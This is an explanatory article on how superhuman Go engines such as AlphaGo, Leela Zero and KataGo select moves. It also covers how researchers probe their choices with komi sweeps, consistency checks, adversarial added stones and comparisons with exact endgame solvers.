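# How experiments probe the strategic choices of superhuman Go programs

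## How does a Go engine choose a move?

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. A Go engine is a complete program that plays the game. The strongest engines combine a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers are set by training, with a search through possible continuations. In March 2016, DeepMind's engine AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Later engines are far stronger than any human in an even game, although the writer Frank Lantz recounts that in 2026 the top-ranked player Shin Jinseo, given a two-stone head start, won two games out of three against the engine KataGo.

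The programmers of these engines supplied the rules of Go and a search method, but the engines learned through training when to attack, what to defend and how to judge a position. Training stored these judgements in tens of millions of numbers. Nobody can read a strategy directly from those numbers, so researchers study the engines by experiment. Following the experiments requires some knowledge of Go and a fairly exact idea of how an engine gets from a position to a move.

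### The rules and their vocabulary

Black moves first. Players place stones on the intersections of the lines, called points, and don't move them afterwards. Stones of one colour that touch along a line form a group, and an empty point next to a group is a liberty of that group. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, a stone in the corner has two, and two stones side by side in the open share six. When a group loses its last liberty, the opponent captures it and removes it from the board.

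If Black holds three of the four points around a white stone, the stone is in atari, which means it has one liberty left and Black can capture it on the next turn. In open space, White can save it by playing on that liberty, because the resulting pair of stones has three liberties.

When a move leaves stones of both colours without liberties, *A short, concise ruleset of Go* specifies that the opponent's stones come off first. This order decides which groups can survive. An eye is an empty point that one group surrounds. If a white group has only one eye, Black can fill all the group's outside liberties and then play inside the eye. That black stone has no liberties, but it takes White's last one, so the white group comes off and the black stone stays.

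A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured this way. For example, white stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, B1 and D1 (letters for columns, numbers for rows) enclose A1 and C1 in the lower left corner. A black stone on A1 would have no liberty while the white group still had C1, so the move would only kill the black stone, and many rule sets forbid it. Black would need to fill both points in one turn. A group with two eyes is therefore permanently safe, or alive. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones remain on the board.

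A ladder is a chase in which White extends a stone out of atari, but the extension leaves it with only two liberties. Black fills one of them, putting the group in atari again. White extends in the other direction, and the pattern repeats in a zigzag across the board. At the edge, White runs out of room and Black captures the whole chain. If a white stone already stands in the path, though, the fleeing group connects to it, gains extra liberties and escapes. This stone, called a ladder breaker, reverses the result even if it is on the far side of the board from where the chase begins.

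A ko is a position in which the two players could capture and recapture single stones forever. It arises when Black captures a white stone and the capturing stone's only liberty is the point the white stone has just left. White could retake at once, and Black could then do the same. The rules prevent this by forbidding a player to recreate a board position that the same player has produced before. White must first play elsewhere, usually making a threat large enough that Black has to answer it, and can then retake.

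In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) summarises the scoring for his engine KataGo, in which players score one point for each place on the board that they occupy or surround at the end of the game. The surrounded places are called territory. Suppose that on a five-by-five practice board, Black has a wall of five stones on the second column and White has a wall on the third. Black scores 10 points, five for the stones and five for the empty column behind them, and White scores 15. Because Black has the advantage of moving first, White also receives compensation points, called komi, typically 7.5 on the full board. If Black ends with 184 of the 361 points and White with 177, Black leads by seven before komi, and White wins by half a point.

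A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a private project, explains that human players then decide together which stones are dead, and play on if they disagree. Engines instead train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board exactly as it stands. If two dead white stones sit inside a black corner, for example, human players would remove them. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, each stone earns White a point and the empty points that touch both colours count for nobody, so Black has to capture the stones before passing. Wu relaxed this slightly in KataGo's training, so that the engine need not capture stones inside an area that would stay safe through any number of consecutive enemy moves.

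### From the board to a first impression

Most later engines take their basic design from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes the input to its network as a stack of 17 board-sized grids of zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the stones of the side to move, in the current position and the seven before it, and eight more do the same for the opponent. The last grid is all ones or all zeros, depending on whose turn it is. The input includes past positions because the current stones alone do not show which ko captures are illegal, and it includes the colour of the side to move because White has komi.

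These grids pass through a long series of convolutional layers. Each layer computes a new number for every point from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, using the same formula across the whole board. Each of AlphaGo Zero's layers applies 256 such formulas and so produces 256 new grids, called channels. The individual numbers are called activations. Most of the layers are grouped in pairs called residual blocks. The network adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute changes to the grids. Each layer carries information only one line further across the board. A stone in one corner therefore takes 18 layers to affect the numbers in the opposite corner, and the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero has 39 layers.

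One pass through the network produces both a policy and a value, which two small sets of layers at the end compute from the channels. The policy is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point of the board and one for passing. The value is a number between −1 (a certain loss for the side to move) and +1 (a certain win). A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of winning.

Not all Go engines still use this architecture. According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and moved its main training run to them from late August. A transformer can combine information from distant points within one layer, so the 18-layer count applies only to the earlier convolutional networks.

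An engine could play the move with the highest policy probability without searching. It would already play at expert level, but search is what makes it superhuman. Silver and colleagues tested a player without search, and it reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The same network with search reached 5,185. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that KataGo's strongest network at the time was comparable without search to one of the hundred best players in Europe, and that with 4,096 steps of search per move it was much stronger than the best humans.

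### One visit of the search

The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves leading to later positions. Each visit (also called a "simulation" or "playout" in the papers) adds one position to the tree. For every move in the tree, the engine stores the policy probability, the number of visits so far and the average value those visits returned.

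A visit begins with selection. Starting from the root, the engine scores each legal move, follows the one with the highest score, and repeats this until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. In the expansion step, it adds that position to the tree. In the evaluation step, it runs the network once on the new position. The network's policy output gives the starting probabilities for the moves from there, and its value output estimates who is winning. In the backup step, the engine goes back along the path to the root, adding one visit to each move and including the new value in that move's average. It reverses the value's sign at alternate levels because what is good for Black is bad for White.

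The score that governs selection is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where

- Q is the average value found so far below the move, from the point of view of the player who makes it;
- P is the probability that the policy gave to the move;
- N is the number of visits so far to all moves from this position together;
- n is the number of visits to this particular move;
- c is a constant that sets how much the second term weighs. Wu uses 1.1 in KataGo, while Silver and colleagues tuned theirs automatically for playing strength.

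The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly but the search has visited little so far. It shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly as other moves do. The bonus dominates early in the search, so visits follow the policy at first and depend mostly on the averages later.

For example, suppose a position has two candidate moves, c = 1.5, and 100 visits so far, so √N is 10. The policy gave move A a probability of 0.9. Move A has received 90 visits, and its average value is 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.9 × 10 / 91, or about 0.25. The policy gave move B a probability of only 0.1. Move B has received 10 visits, but its average value is 0.30. Its score is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 11, or about 0.44. The next visit therefore goes to B, even though the policy gave A a higher probability.

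The bonuses in this example are nearly equal, 0.148 for A and 0.136 for B, because the visits had been split in the same proportion as the policy. Wu notes that, in general, visits under this rule would stay roughly proportional to the policy if all moves looked equally good. Only a difference in the averages makes the search depart from those proportions.

At the end of the search, AlphaGo Zero in its strongest setting plays the move with the most visits, whatever its average. After 100 visits that is still A, with 90 visits against 10, even though B has the better average. If the two averages did not change, the next 115 visits would all go to B, and B would overtake A at visit 181. With the same network and position, an engine would therefore play A if limited to 150 visits and B if limited to 200. An experiment on an engine's choices means little unless the experimenter states the number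 of visits.

The engine counts visits instead of just comparing averages because an average over three or four visits may be a fluke, while a move gets a large share of the visits only if it still looks good after repeated checks. Wu's test matches used a refinement called a lower confidence bound, which compares moves by a cautious estimate of their value that is lower when the average is still uncertain. KataGo's final move is therefore usually, though not always, the most visited one.

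The policy also determines which moves the search leaves out. KataGo has no average value for a move it has never visited, so it starts from the value of the current position and subtracts a penalty of up to 0.2. Under the settings in Wu's paper, with c = 1.1, the bonus for a move with a probability of 0.001 takes roughly 33,000 visits to make up for that penalty, if the moves already searched hold their value. At the visit counts common in play and research, the search can miss a good move to which the network gives a very low probability. More visits make the search more likely to find such moves, but not at a fixed rate.

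### How self-play trains the network

AlphaGo Zero's network began with random numbers and played random moves. Silver and colleagues then let the engine play against itself, with 1,600 visits for each move, about 0.4 seconds of computing. From each position of each game they kept three things: the position, the share of visits that each move received, and the eventual winner. Training adjusts the network so as to reduce

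(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1 for the side to move), v is the network's value, π is the share of visits for each move and p is the network's policy. (The full formula also has a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.) The first part is small when the value predicts the winner well. The second is smallest when the policy matches the outcome of the search.

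Suppose the search in the worked example had run to 200 visits and finished with 90 for A and 110 for B. Training would then push the policy for B up from 0.10 towards 0.55, its share of the visits. In a similar position, the next search would consider B early and use its visits to explore what follows. Search improves on the network, the network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search better. DeepMind ran this loop for three days and 4.9 million games, after which AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days and 29 million games.

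Self-play needs variety, or the engine would keep repeating the same few games. For the first 30 moves of each training game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random in proportion to their visits, so a move with 10 of 100 visits had a one in ten chance of being played. It also mixed random noise into the policy at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search would try unlikely moves at least occasionally. Wu also made KataGo give a minimum number of visits to every move the search had begun to try. Most of these forced visits go to bad moves, so he subtracts them before training to keep the policy from learning to recommend those moves.

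The training targets also determine what the outputs mean. The policy estimates how this engine's search would distribute its visits among the possible moves. The value estimates who would win if two copies of the engine played out the game, which may differ from who would win under perfect play. Training tends to correct errors in positions that self-play reaches often, but it doesn't ensure that either output is accurate in positions that self-play rarely reaches.

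### How the engines differ

Four engines matter for the experiments.

| Engine | Learned from | Input to the network | Evaluation of a new position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–2016) | Human games, then self-play | Stones and hand-made features | A value network and fast simulated games |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play | Stones, recent history, side to move | One network |
| Leela Zero | Self-play, with some games from another engine | As AlphaGo Zero, plus one grid for the side to move | One network |
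| KataGo (from 2019) | Self-play | Stones, history, rules, komi and hand-made features | One network, which also predicts score and ownership |

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol had separate networks for policy and value. Its designers first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts. To evaluate a position, the program combined the value network's estimate with rollouts, which are quick games played out to the end by a much simpler move-picker. According to DeepMind's announcement (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), AlphaGo Zero used no human games, hand-made features or rollouts, and it had one network in place of two. Silver and colleagues found that combining policy and value in one network slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. The gain came partly from saved computing time and, in their view, more from making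 both tasks share one description of the position.

They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-play network did (54 per cent correct against 49), but the self-play engine became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero's network, but volunteers trained a public reproduction, Leela Zero, over several years. It follows the original almost exactly. The one change to the input, a second grid for the side to move, removed a slight bias in favour of Black. Leela Zero is useful for studying a network's internals because its input contains only stones and turn order, so the network must compute any information about liberties or ladders from the stones.

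KataGo's original network, by contrast, takes in 18 grids and ten further numbers, and several of the grids contain ready-made Go knowledge. Three mark the stones of groups with exactly one, two or three liberties. Three more mark stones that a ladder can capture, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns ago, and another marks moves that would catch an opponent's group in a ladder. Others show points where ko forbids a move and areas that are certain to survive. The ten numbers include komi and the version of the ko rule in force. An ordinary program computes all of this before the network runs. Supplying ladder information makes sense because AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues because they are among the first things human beginners learn. But the same inputs make KataGo a poor choice for studying how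 a network works out a ladder by itself, and the main ladder experiment used Leela Zero.

KataGo's extra outputs are as important to researchers as its extra inputs. The network predicts the final score in points, with a margin of uncertainty, and which side will own each point of the board at the end, from −1 for the opponent to +1 for the side to move. Wu introduced these predictions to speed up training. If an engine loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the ownership map shows the error at the points of that corner, while the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. In Wu's tests, a version without the score and ownership outputs needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. A version without the hand-made inputs and two small shortcuts for the end of the game needed about 1.55 times as much. These factors come from runs of about two days each, and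 Wu describes them as approximate.

The ownership map is now also used to see how the network assesses each part of the board, but it does not choose the move. Wang and colleagues describe ownership as one of several auxiliary outputs used only for training. A wrong ownership map is therefore evidence of a misjudgement somewhere in the network, but it does not show whether that misjudgement caused a particular bad move.

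Wu also added global pooling at several places in KataGo's network. It takes the average and the maximum of a channel over the entire board and makes them available at every point. Distant parts of the board can then influence each other without information having to travel line by line, which helps because a ko fight in one corner depends on threats in the others. Another change was to vary the amount of search during training. A full search on one turn in four supplied the examples for the network, while quick searches on the other turns let games finish sooner and gave the value estimate more game results to learn from. The original run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, and Wu roughly estimated that it was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero's. A public run on volunteers' computers has continued since November 2020 and produced more than 106 million training games.

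### What an experimenter can study separately

An experimenter can switch off the search and run the network once on a position. They can record the policy and the value, add or remove one stone and record them again, or read the network's internal activations. Any sign of calculation must then come from inside the network, because no tree search has explored continuations.

Comparing the policy with the distribution of visits shows what search adds. Running the same position at 1, 100 and 10,000 visits shows whether the engine's preferred move changes, when it changes, and which continuation changed the averages. In the example with moves A and B, the policy gave A nine times the probability of B, but the search preferred B once it had visited B ten times.

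The move played depends on both, and on the visit limit and the rule for choosing a move when the search ends. Of these, an ordinary game record shows only the move. If the record shows move A, a reader can't tell whether the search had confirmed A or had run out of visits before move B overtook it. Outside researchers have little besides these records for studying AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, because the networks of both programs remain private.

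## What can be learned from an engine's moves alone?

Researchers can give KataGo or Leela Zero any position, record its move, then change one thing and record its move again. If the move differs, the choice depends on what they changed, provided that everything else stayed the same, which is the hard part to ensure.

### One change at a time

An experimenter first needs to know how much an engine's choice of move varies when the position and settings stay the same. According to KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the engine by default rotates or reflects the board at random whenever it runs the network, and picks a new random seed each time it starts. The network's outputs differ slightly between the eight orientations, so two searches of the same position can end on different moves. Searching with several processor threads adds more variation, because the order in which visits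 finish changes from run to run. KataGo's own symmetry test avoids both problems by using one thread, a fixed seed and no random rotation or reflection. Alternatively, an experimenter can repeat each search many times and report how often the engine chooses each move.

The simplest experiment is to raise the number of visits from one, where the policy alone decides the move. But KataGo's visit limit includes search left over from the previous turn, so if 50 old visits still apply, a limit of 200 allows only 150 new ones. The sample settings also cut the search to 40 per cent when the engine's evaluation passes a threshold of 0.95, so that human opponents wait less. A careful experimenter turns this reduction off and starts every search from an empty tree.

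To measure how much worse a particular move is than the engine's preferred one, the experimenter forces it by playing it on the board, then has the engine evaluate the result. If KataGo estimates that Black will win by 3 points after its preferred move and by 1.5 points after the forced one, the forced move loses 1.5 points. An ordinary search might have given that move only two or three visits, while forcing it devotes the whole search to it. Both evaluations still come from the same engine, so a blind spot in its network can distort them. The choice of unit also affects the result, because a player who leads by 40 points can lose five of them with almost no change in the win rate.

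Adding or removing a single stone tests whether the engine's choice depends on that stone. If the engine runs out of a ladder when a ladder breaker is on the board and abandons the stone when it isn't, the choice depended on the breaker. The new stone may also change the score or the liberties of its neighbours, so a good experiment includes a control stone nearby that should not affect the ladder. The network's input also includes recent positions, so adding a stone by playing it as a move changes the history as well as the board. KataGo ignores the earlier history by default when it analyses a position but uses it when it plays a game, so the two modes can produce different results for the same stones.

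Rotating or reflecting the board should change only the coordinates of the engine's move. Any other difference means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. KataGo's random rotation has to be off for this test, because it mixes the orientations being compared.

Changing komi changes what a player needs to win without moving any stones. KataGo takes komi as an input, but Leela Zero trained only with 7.5 points for White. Its two input grids for the side to move also encode which side receives komi, and David Wu has pointed out that an experimenter can fill them with fractions between 0 and 1 to imitate a smaller komi, though nothing in training guarantees a sensible result. As Wu remembers it, many Leela Zero networks gave fairly reasonable intermediate values, while some of the later and larger ones gave nonsense. He guesses that larger networks have more freedom to behave arbitrarily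 between the two inputs they trained on. A strange result may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input and reveal little about how the engine treats a lead.

### Does an engine that is ahead play safe?

AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero learned only from wins and losses, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by 50. Suppose Black has two candidate moves. Move A wins by 2 points 97 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 2. Move B wins by 12 points 94 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 12. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), A is worth 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 and B is worth 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. An engine that chooses moves only by this value plays A, which raises its chance of winning by three percentage points but lowers its average margin by almost nine points.

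An engine trained only to win, whatever the margin, can also lose points without being cautious. If every reasonable move wins 99 per cent of the time, its training hasn't taught it to prefer the larger win, and tiny errors in its estimates of the winning chances determine which move it plays. A move that gives up points while the engine is ahead is therefore weak evidence that it is playing safe.

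KataGo works differently, because Wu wanted it to be useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. Its search maximises

sign(x) + c · f((x − x₀) / b)

where

- x is the final margin in points, so sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss;
- f is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1;
- x₀ is the average score that the network predicts when the search begins;
- b is the width of the board;
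- c is the weight of the score, which Wu set at 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and then at 0.4.

One such curve is (2/π) arctan, with c = 0.4, b = 19 and x₀ = 5. It gives move A a value of about 0.90 and move B about 0.95, so the preference reverses. Because x₀ moves with the expected score, a few more points still add some value when the engine is far ahead. The curve flattens at both ends, so an unlikely gain of 50 points adds little.

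A komi sweep could show whether KataGo still plays safe when it leads. Experimenters would choose a position with Black to move in which KataGo expects Black to win by 10 points at a komi of 7.5. Black would have a quiet defensive move and an invasion available. The experimenters would raise komi one point at a time to 27.5, turning Black's expected lead of 10 into a deficit of about 10. At each of the 21 settings, they would run 20 fresh searches of 1,000 visits and count how often KataGo chose each move. They would then force each move in turn and record the expected score and KataGo's uncertainty about that score.

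If KataGo plays A throughout, the lead doesn't affect this choice. If it changes to B near the komi at which the lead disappears, the lead matters, but the reason for playing A when ahead could be caution or indifference. A is cautious only if it has both a lower expected score and a narrower margin of uncertainty than B. If the margins of uncertainty are equal, A is just a worse move after which the leader can still expect to win. Repeating the sweep without search would show whether the policy alone makes the same switch. Setting c to zero during the search would show how much the score term contributes, although the policy would still reflect any effects of training with that term.

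Two of KataGo's default settings could ruin this experiment. The first makes KataGo play more safely or more aggressively when the komi is unusual, as if it were stronger or weaker than its opponent. This adjustment applies only when KataGo is playing a game, so the sweep should use analysis mode or switch the adjustment off. The second setting reduces the number of visits in winning positions, so a change of move where KataGo's lead is largest might come from the reduced search.

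This design is an illustration, and its numbers are not results. Published work has used the same idea for other purposes. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes a network that predicts a win rate for every komi. When the win rate at the real komi leaves a chosen range, the program shifts its komi towards an imaginary value that would bring the win rate back into that range. The shift gets smaller as the game goes on. In *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018) modelled the win rate as an S-shaped function of komi. The komi at which the curve crosses 50 per cent gives the estimated lead, and the curve's steepness indicates how settled the game is. They trained engines on a seven-by-seven board and built a family of players that aim for larger wins. Both studies used engines designed to respond to the margin, so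 they do not show how an engine responds without such a design.

### Errors that need no answer key

Nobody plays well enough to grade a superhuman engine's moves one by one, but if two of its evaluations contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used such contradictions to look for errors in chess engines. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as the Go engines do.

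Fluri and colleagues compared a chess engine's evaluations, on a scale from −1 to +1, for pairs of positions that should have the same value. One check rotated or reflected the board. Since pawns move in only one direction, this check required 200,000 artificial positions without pawns or castling. The other checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games and either swapped the colours, played the only legal move, or played the engine's recommended move. The researchers removed nearly all randomness from the search and gave it 400 visits.

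| Change to the position | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The large errors are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master game, the engine gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate.

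With more search, the engine fails the recommended-move check less often. With a single visit, 11.2 per cent of the evaluations differed by more than 0.25, compared with 0.5 per cent at 100 visits and 0.03 per cent at 3,200. Gains were slower after the first hundred visits. An eightfold increase from 400 visits to 3,200 reduced the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the threshold. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and combined the positions with the largest contradictions. At 1,600 visits it found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did.

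If an engine's evaluations contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Consistent evaluations aren't necessarily correct, since an engine can misjudge a position identically in all eight orientations of the board. Comparing evaluations before and after the recommended move is also a slightly imperfect check, because the outcome becomes a little more certain with every move, so very small differences are not necessarily errors.

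The rotation check suits Go better than chess because stones have no direction of movement, so the check works on any position from a real game. Swapping the colours also works if komi changes sides. However, the percentages above come from one 2023 chess network and cannot be used as estimates for KataGo.

### Two stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested Go engines on altered positions from real games. They added one or two stones that should make no difference and looked for cases in which the engine then chose a losing move.

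The experimenters used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner to decide whether a stone mattered. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in an area that already belonged firmly to one side and adding it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. An attack on the engine's move succeeded if the new move lowered the examiner's estimate by at least 50 percentage points, while the original move was still good on the altered board. The added stones might also distort the examiner's estimates, so the experimenters also used it to evaluate the position after the original move.

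In one example, Black can capture a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo with 50 visits finds the move. After the experimenters add stones at B19 and P1, far from the fight, KataGo plays E11 instead, which saves four black stones but lets the white group live.

The main test with search used 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. With up to two added stones, the method found a losing move in all 19 games when KataGo had 1, 5, 10 or 25 visits, and in 13 games (68 per cent) when it had 50. With only one added stone, it found a losing move in 4 games at 50 visits. A separate attack on the estimated win rate succeeded in 11 games (58 per cent) at 50 visits. The paper's abstract gives 58 per cent as the rate for losing moves, but in the detailed results that figure is for the win-rate attack.

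These figures are shares of games, and a game counted if it had even one bad position among its altered positions, which numbered around 600,000 per game on average. The experiment therefore shows that such errors exist in most of the games, but it is little help in estimating how often KataGo would make one by chance. The results also cover only searches of up to 50 visits, far fewer than a strong player would normally give the engine.

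Lan and colleagues showed 100 examples to three amateur players to test whether the mistakes were as obvious as they looked. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases. They recognised every losing move the network had chosen without search, but only 70 per cent of those chosen with search, because search had removed the crudest errors.

The added stones entered the record as the latest moves. Part of their effect came from this order, and part from the stones themselves. When the experimenters changed the history of the example so that White's last move was at E3, beside the fight, the network found E1 even without search. They then averaged the policy over two versions of the history that ended with different moves. The success rate of one-stone attacks on the network alone fell from 84 per cent of games to 58, and that of two-stone attacks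 fell from 100 per cent to 89.

Wang and colleagues object that the resulting history is unrealistic, because it implies that KataGo has just chosen to waste a move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Their own trained adversaries beat KataGo through normal play. The objection is sound if the question is whether an opponent could exploit these errors in a game, but it has less force against the experiment as a study of how KataGo chooses moves. Apart from ko, the order of past moves does not affect which move is best in Go, yet the experiment showed that it affects KataGo's choice.

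### Comparison with perfect play

In some endgames, a program can compute the right answer. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), a University of Alberta study that began as a master's thesis (Husna, 2024, *Analyzing KataGo*), compares KataGo with an exact solver on such endgames. In these positions, most of the board already belongs to one side and only small, separate areas remain open. The solver values each area separately and finds the move that gains the most overall. If no single move is clearly best, it searches the remaining candidates. It can handle solutions more than 60 moves long.

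The researchers started with 22 problems from a mathematical book on Go endgames by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. A second set modified the same problems so that safe stones separated the areas and the solver could treat each area independently. The researchers then played out perfect games from nine of the modified problems, which gave 126 more positions. Simplified versions of one large problem, C.11, provided another 371.

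The tests used a strong KataGo network with 18 blocks and a weak one with 6. Any optimal move counted as correct. Each test was run five times because results varied between runs. The error rates below are calculated from the reported average numbers of correct moves.

| Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
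| 22 original problems | 60% | 42% | 56% | 26% |
| 22 modified problems | 65% | 38% | 59% | 24% |
| 126 from perfect games | 22% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| 371 versions of C.11 | 4% | 0.4% | 3% | 0.3% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two. In the hard sets, 100 visits helped the strong network far more than the weak one. A search guided by poor judgements spends many of its visits on the wrong continuations.

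In matches against the solver, KataGo used the strong network with 500 visits, according to the paper (the thesis lists the matches under 100 visits). It kept its win in 90.8 per cent of the games that started from the perfect-game positions. That is lower than its success rate on single moves, as expected, since a game requires several correct moves in a row.

Husna and Müller also separated moves that preserve the best result from those that gain the most locally. In positions from perfect games with one clearly dominant gain, the strong network with 100 visits preserved the result 97.6 per cent of the time, but chose a move with the largest gain only 85 per cent of the time. For the versions of C.11, the figures were 100 and 73.8 per cent. This gap is consistent with an engine trained mainly to win. If two moves both lead to a win by half a point, neither the result nor KataGo's score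 term favours the one a mathematician would call best.

The researchers then doubled the visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but still solved only about 60 per cent of the hard problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In the modified version of C.11, the winning moves (G13, L4, P9 and Q17) received few visits at first. After 1,600 visits the search raised its estimate of P9, and KataGo chose it. With deeper search the estimate fell again, and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. Its win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so it never clearly distinguished them from the winning ones.

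In the original problem C.3, only K1 wins. KataGo suggested three other moves in different searches, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to F11, a losing move that the policy had given a low probability. KataGo rated White's chances below 40 per cent after every move, including the winning one.

If the network repeats a mistake in most of the later positions the search visits, more visits only make the wrong average more stable. The errors cluster in endgames with long corridors, which are narrow open strips whose values differ by small fractions of a point. Husna and Müller conclude that the network hasn't learned the relative values of moves in these corridors and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. They also cite an earlier comparison of Leela Chess Zero with perfect endgame play in chess, in which a small search sometimes replaced the network's correct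 move with a wrong one.

The puzzles are artificial, and their half-point margins make small mistakes unusually likely to change the result, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary games. The error rates also come from one version of KataGo and two of its older, convolutional networks.

### The same move from different procedures

In 98 per cent of the perfect-game positions, the strong network with 100 visits chose a move that was optimal according to the solver. The solver finds these moves by dividing the board into independent areas and comparing their exact values. KataGo instead combines learned judgements with a search of the whole board. The positions with long corridors exposed a difference between the two programs, but someone who had seen only the other positions could easily have concluded that KataGo does the same arithmetic as the solver.

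Ladders are a case where the difference would be even harder to see. KataGo and Leela Zero may both play the same move elsewhere instead of running out of a losing ladder. KataGo's network receives the ladder's outcome as an input, but Leela Zero's has to compute it from the stones. It might follow the zigzag across the board step by step, or it might have learned which stones along the diagonal usually matter. More test positions could rule out a crude version of either explanation, but a sufficiently good shortcut would pass every test that a real calculation passes. Researchers have to look at the network's activations to find out which method it uses.

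## How does engine play differ from human play?

### Move 37

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Players usually approach an enemy stone lower down, because a stone this high leaves the opponent a lot of territory underneath. Google wrote after the match that the chance of a human playing the move had been 1 in 10,000.

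The figure of 1 in 10,000 for Move 37 came from AlphaGo's own calculations, according to Google Arts & Culture. It was not counted from past games, because by move 37 almost every game has reached a position that no earlier game contained. Google's *AlphaGo* announcement explains that DeepMind had trained the program's networks on 30 million moves by human experts, until they predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. The estimate therefore measures how poorly Move 37 fitted the patterns in those games. Researchers could not test the estimate for this one position, but they could test such estimates as a group by collecting all the moves to which the network gave about that probability and counting how often experts played them.

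AlphaGo could still choose the move because its search can overrule a low policy probability, but only after the search has visited the move. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* found nothing in AlphaGo's published design that guarantees the search tries every legal move at least once.

A network trained on expert games gives tiny probabilities to moves that experts never play. Most of those moves are bad, so a low probability doesn't show that a move is good. Nor does it show that only a machine could find the move, since Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, still couldn't tell which it was after watching the whole game.

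Judging the quality of Move 37 requires comparing what follows it with what follows the alternatives. The game's win-rate curve doesn't make this comparison. An engine's evaluation already assumes good play from both sides, so a strong move leaves it roughly unchanged, and a jump usually means that the opponent has made a mistake. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, re-evaluated the game using KataGo with 500 visits per position and found the largest jump in AlphaGo's favour at move 50, which is not evidence against Move 37.

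Creativity is harder still, because the word usually implies that a move is both new and valuable, and perhaps that the player found it in a certain way. The probability is evidence only of how new a move is compared with the games in the training data.

### Comparing moves by the million

The simplest way to compare people and engines over many games is to count how often they choose the same move. This method counts a move that loses a tenth of a point and a move that loses the game as equal disagreements. The match rate is also a poor guide to strength. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted professional moves less accurately than one trained on human games, yet AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player.

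Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used a graded measure instead. For each position, they let an engine choose a move and then had it evaluate the board after its own move and after the human's:

gap = V(after the engine's move) − V(after the human's move)

Here V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If this estimate is 54 per cent after the engine's move and 51 per cent after the human's, the gap is three percentage points. If both choose the same move, the gap is zero.

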